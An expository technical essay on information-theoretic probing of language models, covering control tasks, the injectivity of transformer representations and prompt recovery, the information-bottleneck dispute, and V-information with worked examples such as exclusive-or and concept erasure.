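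The controls used in practice do not meet these assumptions. A type-level control keeps the word, and in English the word alone provides at least 3.22 bits about the tag. If R′ were independent of Y, the gain would equal I(R;Y), with nothing subtracted for the information the word provides. For their control labels, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word type a fixed random label, so a representation that identifies the word also determines its random label.

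Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found direct evidence that success on random labels depends on the representation as well as the probe. They assigned a random part-of-speech tag to each distinct word and trained probes on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. A probe with hidden layers predicted the random tags with 69.6% accuracy from the trained model, but only 45.7% after they reset the model's weights at random. Always guessing the most common tag would have given 6.6%.

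The mutual informations are constant within a single representation, so they do not affect how the criteria rank probes. But D₃ depends on how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels, while D₂ depends on how well it learns real tags from single words. The theory does not imply that these two errors are correlated.

Zhu and Rudzicz also tested the claim on English, French and Spanish data from Universal Dependencies. They varied the probes' learning rate, training time, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), depth and width, and averaged four runs for each setting. They measured accuracy with randomised labels and cross-entropy with randomised representations, and the two criteria ranked the probes very similarly. For multilingual BERT, both favoured a hidden layer of 40 to 80 units over simpler probes. Belinkov calls the criteria almost equivalent, which fits these results better than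 the theory's exact equivalence.

When a probe is chosen by either difference, it can score higher by doing worse on the control, because D₂ and D₃ enter the formulas with a plus sign. Pimentel and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the best probe for BERT and the best probe for the control separately.

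## Why every layer holds all the information in the input

If a layer of a network gives every sentence a unique vector, that vector contains exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does. Suppose probes tag words with 97% accuracy from one layer and 80% from another. As long as both layers keep all inputs distinct, they have the same mutual information with the tags.

Pimentel and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2020 by assuming that BERT gives different inputs different representations. In 2025, other researchers proved a similar property for language models that generate text.

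### The argument in full

The first step is to show that processing cannot add information. The gain from context is a conditional mutual information because the control is a function of R. A representation R = φ(X) is likewise a function of the input, so the same derivation gives

I(X;Y) − I(R;Y) = I(X;Y | R).

The right-hand side is never negative, so I(R;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). This is the data-processing inequality, and the loss is exactly I(X;Y | R). φ loses information about Y only when it gives the same output to inputs with different label probabilities, as the cue in the *love* example did with *to* and *of*.

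Now suppose that φ is injective. Each output then has only one possible input, so an inverse function φ⁻¹ recovers X from R. Applying φ⁻¹ is also processing, so the inequality covers it too:

I(X;Y) = I(φ⁻¹(R);Y) ≤ I(R;Y).

The two inequalities together leave only I(R;Y) = I(X;Y). In a network with L layers, where each layer computes its output from the one before, it is enough for the last layer to be injective:

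I(X;Y) ≥ I(R₁;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(R_L;Y) = I(X;Y).

All the terms in between must also be equal, because a later layer cannot restore information that an earlier one lost. The argument does not depend on what Y is, so the equality holds for part of speech, sentiment and the number of letters in the third word. It does not depend on training either, so if an untrained network is injective, its layers have the same mutual information with the tags as those of a trained one.

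An injective code can be much simpler than a neural network. Take a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), number them from 1 to 32,000, and read each sentence as a number in base 32,001. A sentence made up of tokens 17, 4 and 902 becomes

17 × 32,001² + 4 × 32,001 + 902 = 17,409,216,923.

No two sentences get the same integer, and repeated division recovers the tokens. The integer therefore contains as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and at least as much as any layer of any network that reads the sentence. Nobody would call it a good representation of syntax. Shuffling the integers at random among the sentences would not change the mutual information, but reading a tag from an integer would then require a table of all the sentences. A probe trained on 10,000 of the shuffled integers would have nothing to go on for the next one. (Encrypted text raises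 the same problem, and it is one of the motivations for V-information.)

### Which vectors identify the sentence

A layer contains one vector per token, but a word-level probe usually receives only one of them. Whether that vector identifies the whole input depends on the type of network. BERT is bidirectional, so each token's vector depends on the tokens before and after it. GPT-2, Llama and most other text generators are causal, so a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it.

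The claim is easiest to satisfy for all the vectors of a layer together. It holds if prompts that differ at position t always have different vectors there. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, whose own proof comes below, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved this for transformers with random weights. The transformer is the architecture behind BERT, GPT-2 and nearly all current language models. Sutter and colleagues also used flexible non-linear maps to match the steps of an algorithm to models' internal states. They scored over 80% on a measure of how well the match works, even though the models were untrained.

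A stronger claim is that a single token's vector in a bidirectional model identifies the entire sentence. Pimentel and colleagues needed this claim to show that the gain from context is a property of language. In a causal model, the claim can hold only for the last token, because no other token's vector is computed from the whole input.

The restriction matters for probing. "Love is blind" and "love your neighbour" begin with the same word, so a causal model gives *love* exactly the same vector in both, although it is a noun in one and a verb in the other. No probe can tell them apart from that vector. For the token at position t, the most that a causal model's vector can contain about Y is

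I(X₁, …, X_t;Y),

the information in the text up to that point. A researcher who compares word-level probes on BERT and GPT-2 is therefore comparing different inputs as well as different networks.

"Every layer" is also slightly too strong when the representation is a single vector. Before the first attention step, the last token's vector depends only on that token and perhaps its position. It can identify the whole prompt only after attention has brought in information from the earlier tokens.

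### From an assumption to a proof

In 2020 Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two contextual vectors are identical. They called the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors with real-valued coordinates. They noted that even if every vector were drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, the probability of drawing the same one twice would be zero.

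This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because a network's vectors aren't random. fastText also has uncountably many vectors available, yet it gives *love* the same one in every sentence. A proof has to show that the network as a whole doesn't map different inputs to the same vector, even though several of its components, taken alone, do merge different vectors. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales vectors to a common size, which discards their original length.

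*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same last-token vector in a causal transformer. This holds both when training begins and after any finite number of training steps.

A model with two weights illustrates the idea. It represents token A by the number w₁ and token B by the number w₂, so the tokens get the same representation only if w₁ = w₂. If one draws the two weights at random from a square, the points where w₁ = w₂ form its diagonal. The diagonal has no area (it has "measure zero"), so a random point has zero probability of landing on it.

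In a real transformer, the condition for a collision is a complicated equation in billions of weights. The proof handles it with real-analytic functions, which near every point equal a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions. This covers attention, layer normalisation and smooth activation functions such as GELU. The squared distance between two prompts' last-token vectors is therefore a real-analytic function of the weights:

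h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

where θ is the list of all weights, s and s′ are the prompts and r is the last-token vector. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. To exclude the first possibility, it is enough to find one setting of the weights at which the two vectors differ.

Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting for every pair of prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens or have different lengths, they set all the weights in the transformer's blocks to zero. Each block then passes its input on unchanged, so the representations at the last token differ as long as the two final tokens (or the two final positions) have different embeddings. If the prompts have the same length and last token but differ earlier, they use one attention head in the first block to make the last token attend almost entirely to the first position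 where the prompts differ and copy information from there. The later blocks again pass their input on unchanged.

Standard initialisation draws the weights from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, so a given pair of prompts collides with probability zero. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are only finitely many pairs. The probability that any of them collides is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, so it is also zero.

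Training could still spoil this. In the two-weight model, an update that replaced both weights with their average would send every starting point to the diagonal. A gradient-descent step moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇ℒ(θ), where ℒ is the training loss and η the step size. Whether such a step can flatten a region in this way depends on its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it stretches or shrinks a small volume. The determinant is real-analytic too, so one non-zero value shows that it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues checked it with all weights at zero, where it works out as

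(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d.

Here d is the number of coordinates in each vector, and w is the difference between the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the distribution the model is learning to predict. The length of w is below 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. Therefore, almost everywhere, a training step can stretch and bend the space of weights but not flatten it, so the probability of a collision stays at zero. The same holds for training on small batches.

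*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends this result to each layer separately. For a given layer, either no setting of the weights makes the map from inputs to last-token vectors injective, or almost every setting does. The paper also generalises the training argument to other smooth update rules, including an idealised version of Adam, the kind of optimiser typically used for language models. The guarantee does not cover clipping of weights or gradients, or low-precision updates, although both are common in practice.

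### Searching for collisions and recovering prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token vectors of all of the roughly 5 billion pairs. No two vectors coincided in any model or layer they tested. The closest pairs they examined in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were nearly identical pieces of Python code, and most of these pairs differed only in the newlines at the end.

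For a more exhaustive test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting vectors. They found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B. Their count of more than 343 billion pairs per model fits only Gemma, which has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, there would be about 13 billion pairs. The test is also less demanding than its size suggests, because the prompts in each pair differ only in their last token, and the vectors compared are the ones at that token.

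They also ran a harder test of the claim. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is always "dog", so predicting it doesn't require the passage. The last-token vectors still differed for every pair of prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.046 in the first layer and 6.2 in the last.

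Injectivity means the prompt can be recovered in principle, and Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers it. SipIt receives the vectors of all positions at one layer and works from left to right. After recovering the preceding tokens, it tries candidates for the token at the current position, runs the model on each, and stops when the computed vector matches the observed one. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying the candidates in random order took over an hour.

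SipIt is feasible because it has access to the vector at every position. For a 20-token prompt, it needs at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million. With only the last token's vector, a brute-force search would have to consider all 50,257²⁰ possible prompts, a number with 95 digits. The proof guarantees that only one of them matches, but Nikolaou and colleagues left finding it efficiently to future work.

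### Where the proof stops

Nikolaou and colleagues name "tying" as one way to produce collisions. Giving two tokens exactly the same embedding does guarantee a collision, because swapping one for the other changes nothing. But "tied embeddings" usually means using one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score the next token, as GPT-2 does. The proof uses separate matrices for these two roles, though it probably still holds when they share one. The argument about initialisation doesn't use the output matrix, and at the all-zero setting the Jacobian determinant is the same, because sharing affects only third-order terms of the loss.

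A more serious gap is that the proof assumes the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Llama and many other recent models instead rotate the vectors from which they compute attention weights. In such a model, the prompts "no" and "no no" produce the same last-token vector whatever the model has learned, because attention averages identical vectors and its weights make no difference. Llama avoids this because its tokenizer normally puts a special start token before the prompt.

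The proof requires activation functions to be real-analytic, and in language models they usually are. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not, because a real-analytic function that is constant on an interval must be constant everywhere. The proof therefore doesn't cover ReLU networks, though they don't necessarily have collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found real-analytic activations in all of them.

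Real computers store numbers with finite precision, which Pimentel and colleagues explicitly ignored in 2020. Finite precision forces some different prompts to share a vector. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so at 16 bits each they can take at most 2^65,536 different values. Specifying one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes almost 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, and the model accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. But nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and the counting argument does not imply that any two real texts share a vector.

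Von Strauss looked for identical last-token vectors at finite precision, using 100,000 film reviews and web texts and Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. He found none at 16 bits, and none after rounding each coordinate to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 pairs of identical vectors, most of them in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no identical vectors in models with 4-bit weights. The two results are compatible because rounding the weights produces a slightly different network whose vectors can still differ by small amounts, while rounding the vectors themselves merges those that are close together.

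The theorem also doesn't cover pooling. Researchers often average the vectors of a word's pieces, as Pimentel and colleagues did, or of all the tokens in a sentence. Different inputs can have the same average even when their separate vectors differ. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average if the vectors are context-free. Averages of contextual vectors may well be injective, since an average of real-analytic functions is real-analytic, but proving this would require finding new weights for each pair of prompts that give the two prompts different averages.

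### Distinct vectors can be hard to tell apart

These are the smallest distances that Nikolaou and colleagues measured between the last-token vectors of any two of their 100,000 prompts:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

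They counted two vectors as clearly distinct if the distance between them was above 0.000001. But in a space with 4,096 dimensions, even vectors 0.001 apart can collide after a very small disturbance. Von Strauss proved that a disturbance can't cause a collision if it moves each vector by less than half the smallest distance between any two, and that some disturbance above that limit can. For the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the limit is 0.0005 for the whole vector, or about 0.000008 per coordinate if the disturbance affects all coordinates equally. The smallest distance among all possible prompts can't be larger than the smallest in this sample, and may be smaller.

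Adding random noise to R makes nearby vectors easy to confuse, so the noisy representation generally contains less information about Y than the input does. The size of this loss depends on how far apart the network places inputs with different labels. Without noise, these distances don't affect mutual information.

The distances between prompts in the table grow in deeper layers. Von Strauss found that this growth comes largely from the vectors getting longer. After he divided the distances by the vectors' average length, those between the hardest-to-separate prompts stayed roughly constant from layer to layer. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret the growth as a sign that deeper layers separate prompts better.

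Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, measured how much of a text can be reconstructed from a single vector. He froze several language models and trained a second network, the decoder, to reproduce the whole input from the last token's final-layer vector. He considered a model invertible only if the decoder could learn this with compute equivalent to about 24 hours on one H100 processor. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the decoder got 35% of the tokens right on 16-token inputs and 5% on 512-token inputs. Decoders for small untrained networks also reached about 5% on 512-token inputs.

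Vectors can hold far more information in readable form. When Badger trained an encoder and a decoder together to reproduce 256-token texts, one architecture recovered 99.6% of the tokens from a single vector. He concludes that ordinary language models' embeddings contain "relatively little input information", though he accepts that they give every input in a finite dataset its own vector. The conclusion does not follow if information means mutual information, because a poor decoder only makes the lower bound on mutual information loose. Badger measured how much a particular kind of decoder can extract with a fixed amount of training.

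### The information-bottleneck dispute

An earlier argument about neural networks depended on the same distinction. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) proposed that training has two phases. The layers first gain information about the label, then compress, losing information about the input that isn't needed to predict the label. This compression supposedly explains why networks generalise to new data. The evidence was a set of plots in which I(X;R), the information a layer contains about the input, rose and then fell during training.

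Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's main example was a small network with 12 binary inputs, which makes 4,096 possible inputs, or 12 bits if all are equally likely. As long as a layer gives each input a different output, I(X;R) stays at exactly 12 bits throughout training and never falls. They obtained a changing quantity by binning, which meant dividing the range of each unit's output, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal intervals and recording only which interval each output fell in.

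A single unit that computes tanh(wx) illustrates what binning can do when x is 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 with equal probability. Tanh flattens out as it approaches 1, so large inputs give almost the same output.

| Weight w | Outputs | Intervals used | Information after binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462, 0.762, 0.905, 0.964 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 5 | all between 0.986 and 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The four outputs differ from one another in both rows, so the unit always contains 2 bits about x. The measured information falls to zero only because the larger weight pushes all the outputs into the top interval.

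Saxe and colleagues made this criticism in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). They traced the compression phase mainly to activation functions like tanh that level off at both ends. They generally saw no compression phase in networks with ReLU units, which don't level off for large inputs, and these networks could generalise just as well.

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) added a little random noise to each unit's output so that I(X;R) could change during training. In some of their experiments it fell as the representations of inputs with the same label formed tight clusters. They argued that binning had been detecting this clustering. The original plots therefore showed a real change in how the vectors were arranged, but not a loss of information in the noiseless network.

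Nikolaou and colleagues see their theorem as a challenge to the bottleneck account, since a transformer that keeps every prompt distinct cannot be learning purely by discarding information. They also examined how the arrangement of the vectors changes across the layers of GPT-2 Small, using 100 prompts with 1,000 possible next tokens each. From the first layer to the last, the vectors' intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of independent directions in which they vary) fell from 20.8 to 16.4. The average smallest distance between them rose from 1.9 to 4.6, although longer vectors may again explain some of that rise.

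## V-information, or what a limited decoder can extract

Mutual information does not depend on how hard it is to read a property from a representation, so it is the same for every layer of a lossless network. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that depends on what the decoder can compute. Its motivating example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but someone who cannot decrypt them learns practically nothing.

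They make the example more precise with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. Anyone may know the public key, which turns a message into ciphertext, but turning it back requires a private key. In RSA's basic form, different messages always have different ciphertexts. A reader with unlimited computing time could therefore encrypt every possible message until one matched. This means that the ciphertext has exactly as much mutual information with the message's topic as the message itself does. To a person or a text classifier without the private key, it is useless all the same. (The argument needs a cipher that unlimited computation can break. A one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, really does remove all the information for anyone without the key.)

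Cryptographers define security against opponents with limited computing power. Xu and colleagues similarly define information for an observer with a limited set of decoders.

### Predictive families and V-entropy

A decoder q takes a representation r and returns a probability q(y | r) for each label y. It must also return probabilities when it receives no input, which Xu and colleagues write as ∅. For a text classifier, ∅ can be an empty string, as Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) suggest in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. A predictive family V is the set of decoders the observer may use, such as all linear classifiers.

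V-entropy is the lowest expected cross-entropy that decoders in V can reach, either without the representation or with it:

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ q(Y | ∅)],

H_V(Y | R) = inf E[−log₂ q(Y | R)],

where both infima run over all q in V. An infimum is a minimum that a family may approach without ever reaching it. If a linear decoder can separate the labels perfectly, for instance, its cross-entropy gets closer and closer to zero as its weights grow, and the V-entropy is zero.

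V-information is the difference between the two:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

This is the formula for mutual information with V-entropies in place of entropies. The expectations still use the true distribution of R and Y, so the observer has limited decoders but, in effect, unlimited data.

### Why a decoder must be able to ignore its input

Xu and colleagues impose one condition, called optional ignorance, on V. Whenever a decoder in V outputs a distribution P for some input, V must also contain a decoder that outputs P for every input, including ∅. The linear probe softmax(Ar + b) meets this condition because setting A to zero leaves a prediction that depends only on b. Hewitt and colleagues point out that setting the first layer's weights on an input to zero has the same effect in a network with hidden layers.

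Without this condition, useless data can make predictions worse. For example, the word *love* was a noun in 75% of its occurrences. Let r be the result of an unrelated coin toss, coded as 1 or −1. Suppose the observer can predict any fixed probability without r, but with r can use only a logistic decoder that has no constant term. Such a decoder gives "noun" the probability σ(wr), where w is a weight and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the logistic function. Without r, the V-entropy is 0.811 bits, the entropy of the tag. With r, the observer does best by setting w to zero, which gives both tags a probability of 1/2, so the V-entropy is 1 bit. The V-information is therefore −0.189 bits.

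The opposite error can also occur. If the observer must predict 50% without input, and r is always 1, the decoder can use r as the missing constant term. The V-entropy then falls from 1 bit to 0.811, so r appears to provide 0.189 bits even though it never changes. Optional ignorance rules out both errors.

### The exclusive-or of two bits

Let R be a pair of independent fair bits, x₁ and x₂, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

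| x₁ | x₂ | Y | Product x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row has probability 1/4. Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. The pair determines Y, so the mutual information I(R;Y) is also 1 bit.

Now let V be the family of linear-logistic decoders, which compute a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and give Y = 1 the probability σ(s). Without input, such a decoder can predict 1/2, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. The V-information depends on whether any choice of weights can bring the cross-entropy below 1 bit when the decoder receives the pair.

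No choice can. The cost of a score s is log₂(1 + e^(−s)) when Y is 1 and log₂(1 + e^s) when Y is 0. Both functions are convex, which means that their curves bend upwards. The average cost of two scores is therefore at least the cost of their average (this is Jensen's inequality). When Y is 1, the two possible scores are w₁ + b and w₂ + b. When Y is 0, they are b and w₁ + w₂ + b. Both pairs have the same average,

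m = b + (w₁ + w₂)/2.

It follows that

cross-entropy ≥ ½ log₂(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ log₂(1 + e^m) = ½ log₂(2 + e^m + e^(−m)).

The sum e^m + e^(−m) is never below 2, so the right-hand side is at least ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. Setting all the weights to zero achieves this minimum, so H_V(Y | R) is exactly 1 bit and the V-information is 0. More training data or a better optimiser would not change this.

Next, add the product x₁x₂ as a third feature. A linear decoder can now use the score

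s = k(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½),

which is k/2 when the bits differ and −k/2 when they match. Its cross-entropy is log₂(1 + e^(−k/2)), or 0.0097 bits for k = 10, and it approaches zero as k grows. The V-information is therefore 1 bit. The mutual information has not changed, because anyone who has the two bits can multiply them.

*LEACE* (2023) generalises the proof to any number of labels and dimensions. If the average vector is the same for every label, no linear decoder can beat a constant prediction under any convex loss. For cross-entropy the converse also holds, so any difference between the averages gives a linear probe some V-information. In the exclusive-or example, the average pair is (½, ½) for both labels, but the average product of the coordinates is 0 when Y is 1 and ½ when Y is 0. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) proves that a constant prediction is optimal for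 polynomial decoders of degree N if the averages of all products of up to N coordinates also match across labels.

A linear classifier can beat chance even when V-information is zero. One that predicts 1 unless both bits are 0 is right in three rows out of four. But a logistic decoder that makes these predictions must be most confident about the row it gets wrong. With w₁ = w₂ = 2 and b = −1, the scores are −1, 1, 1 and 3, and the cross-entropy is 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for assigning both labels equal probability. Training a probe on cross-entropy would not produce this classifier, because the optimum has all weights at zero.

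*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a similar warning about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When the positive and negative classes have equal averages, a linear score can still have an informative AUROC. But a linear probe fitted to the optimum of a strictly convex loss gives every example in the fitting data the same score, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5.

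### Non-negativity, independence and asymmetry

Like mutual information, V-information is never negative. Optional ignorance lets the observer discard R and repeat the best prediction made without it, so H_V(Y | R) cannot exceed H_V(Y).

V-information is also zero when R and Y are independent. Whatever distribution a decoder outputs for a particular r, V contains a decoder that always outputs that distribution, so the distribution's expected log loss is at least H_V(Y). Averaging over all values of r gives H_V(Y | R) ≥ H_V(Y). Since V-information cannot be negative, the two are equal. Zero mutual information also implies independence, but the exclusive-or example shows that zero V-information does not, so a linear probe that finds nothing does not show that the property is absent.

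V-information is also asymmetric. In the exclusive-or example, a linear decoder gets 0 bits about Y from the pair. In the other direction, a linear softmax decoder uses Y to predict which of the four pairs occurred. Without Y, the pair's V-entropy is 2 bits. With Y, the decoder can narrow the four pairs down to two, so the V-information is 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues give a more extreme example from cryptography, which relies on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert. If V contains every decoder that runs in polynomial time, the input of such a function provides far more V-information about the output than the output does about the input. They see this asymmetry as an advantage when the direction of a relationship matters. In a test on simulated data for 20 genes, V-information did better than four estimators of mutual information at inferring which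 genes regulate which others.

Shannon entropy also satisfies the chain rule, H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X), which lets researchers split the uncertainty about several variables into parts. V-entropy does not always satisfy the rule, and Xu and colleagues list this among the theory's limitations.

### Information that computation creates

By the data-processing inequality, no computation on R can increase its mutual information with Y. But computation can increase V-information, as the product feature shows. Decryption is a more extreme case. If t decrypts a message X and V is a set of text classifiers, then I_V(t(X) → Y) can be large even though I_V(X → Y) is close to zero.

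A version of the inequality still holds if applying t and then any decoder in V is equivalent to applying some decoder in V directly. An observer with R can then make every prediction that an observer with t(R) can, so t cannot increase the V-information. For linear probes, this condition is met when t rotates, stretches or projects the vectors, but not when it multiplies two coordinates. A network layer that applies a non-linear function can therefore make a property easier for a linear probe to read, even though the layer has no access to the original text.

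Xu and colleagues tested a related idea on 20-frame videos of two moving digits. They made the movement deterministic, so, they note, every pair of frames has the same mutual information. V-information for an observer restricted to one kind of neural network still varied enough with the distance between frames to recover their order, as long as the frames were fewer than nine steps apart. Like the layers of a lossless network, the frames differ in how easily one can predict something from them, and mutual information does not measure this difference.

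Computation can create usable information, which causes problems for anyone trying to remove it. In concept erasure, researchers edit a representation so that a chosen family of decoders can no longer predict an attribute such as gender. *LEACE*, for example, makes the average vectors of all the classes equal while changing the representation as little as possible. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) asked whether the attribute can reappear in the predictions of a later classifier. In their counterexample, which resembles exclusive-or, the vectors form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, arranged so that a linear decoder gets practically no information about the attribute. A linear classifier with four classes can identify the quadrant, and a decoder that receives only the predicted class can then recover almost the full bit.

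For a classifier with two classes, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that such a leak is impossible, but only for decoders that can output just two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ. Without this restriction, a leak can occur. In the exclusive-or example, an ordinary logistic decoder gets 0 bits about Y from the original pair, but 0.311 bits from only the predictions of the classifier that is right in three rows out of four.

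An attribute hidden from one family of decoders can also be recovered by another. Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide attributes such as gender or age from one family, then tried to recover those attributes with a different one. Decoders usually extracted more from representations trained against a different family than from those trained against their own. In one case, a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.857.

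### Mutual information and R² as special cases

If V contains every possible decoder, V-information equals mutual information. The cross-entropy of a decoder is H(Y | R) plus its expected divergence from the true probabilities. V then contains a decoder that outputs the true probabilities, whose divergence is zero, so H_V(Y | R) = H(Y | R). The same argument without input gives H_V(Y) = H(Y).

A very different family leads to R², the share of variance that a regression explains. Here Y is a number, such as the pitch of a speaker's voice. Each decoder predicts a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½, whose mean μ is a linear function of r, or any constant when there is no input. The density of this distribution is e^(−(y−μ)²)/√π, so the cost of an observation, in natural logarithms, is

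(y − μ)² + ½ ln π.

Without input, the best choice for μ is the average of Y, and the expected squared error is the variance of Y. With input, the best decoder is ordinary linear regression. The constant ½ ln π cancels, which leaves

I_V(R → Y) = Var(Y) − (mean squared error) = R² × Var(Y).

If Y is a vector, the sum of its coordinates' variances replaces Var(Y). The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

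The factor Var(Y) makes the result depend on the scale of Y. With a variance of 4 and an R² of 0.6, the V-information is 2.4 nats. If the researcher records the same values in units half as large, the variance is 16 and the V-information is 9.6 nats, although the representation has not changed. Mutual information does not depend on units. If R and Y are jointly normal, it is −½ ln(1 − 0.6), or 0.46 nats, on either scale. R² does not depend on units either. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) use R² to measure how well one network's vectors predict another's, dividing by the variance so that the score lies between 0 and 1.

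In this example the V-information is about five times the mutual information. A limited observer appears to extract more information than exists, because the fixed variance of ½ makes the prediction without input far too narrow.

### When a larger family finds more

Enlarging V never raises a V-entropy, because the infimum runs over more decoders. V-information can still fall, because it is the V-entropy without the input minus the V-entropy with the input, and the first may drop more than the second.

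In a small example, Y is a fair coin toss and R is an exact copy of it. Every predictor in the restricted family assigns 90% probability to one outcome and 10% to the other. The outcome that gets 90% can be fixed or depend on R.

| Family | H_V(Y) | H_V(Y \| R) | V-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 90/10 predictions | 1.737 bits | 0.152 bits | 1.585 bits |
| All decoders | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

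The restricted family satisfies optional ignorance because it includes a constant predictor for each of its two possible predictions. Yet under this family, R has 1.585 bits of V-information about a coin toss with an entropy of 1 bit. Without R, the observer must assign 90% probability to one outcome, and the other outcome occurs half the time. Much of the apparent information in R comes from avoiding this poor prediction.

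The problem disappears if both families predict Y equally well without input. H_V(Y) is then the same for both, so V-information is at least as high for the larger family. Ethayarajh and colleagues state this condition as a requirement that both families can model the label distribution. Linear classifiers and neural networks with a softmax output can usually do this.

Almudévar and Ortega's measurements fit this rule. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models by reconstructing one layer's vectors from the other's with progressively larger families of maps. The first family contained roughly distance-preserving maps such as rotations, the second added uniform scaling, and the third allowed any linear map plus a constant. The score increased at each step for every pair. Two layers that look quite different to an observer limited to rotations can therefore look nearly identical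 to one with a larger family.

### Two readings of one probe score

Most probes can make any constant prediction. A linear probe with a constant term can ignore the representation and reproduce the label frequencies, which makes H_V(Y) equal to H(Y). Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, therefore use H(Y) directly in their definition of V-information. For a trained probe q from such a family,

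H(Y) − cross-entropy of q ≤ I_V(R → Y) ≤ I(R;Y).

The first inequality holds because no probe in V has an expected cross-entropy below H_V(Y | R). The second holds because H_V(Y | R) is at least H(Y | R). The left-hand side, the bound that Pimentel and colleagues computed in 2020, is therefore both a lower bound on mutual information and an estimate of V-information. The estimate is exact when q is the best decoder in V.

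The claims differ in what counts as an error. The probe's expected divergence from the true probabilities has two parts:

expected divergence = [H_V(Y | R) − H(Y | R)] + [cross-entropy of q − H_V(Y | R)].

The first bracket is the information that no decoder in V can extract, and the second is how far the trained probe falls short of the best one in V. Both are errors when estimating mutual information, but only the second is an error when estimating V-information, which is meant to reflect the limits of the decoders in V. A finite test set also introduces sampling error, for which Xu and colleagues derive bounds.

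In the exclusive-or example, a perfectly trained linear probe scores 0 bits. This is only a lower bound on the mutual information between the pair and Y, and it is uninformative because mutual information is never negative. But 0 bits is the exact linear V-information, since linear decoders can extract nothing about Y from the pair. A researcher interested in mutual information should therefore try a more powerful probe, but one interested in linear V-information has no reason to, because that probe would measure a different quantity.

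Researchers have interpreted the same formula in both ways. Dubois and colleagues note that V-information coincides with a lower bound that earlier work had used to approximate mutual information, but they regard it as "the correct criterion rather than an estimate". Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. Choosing linear probes, for example, means hypothesizing that the network encodes the property linearly.

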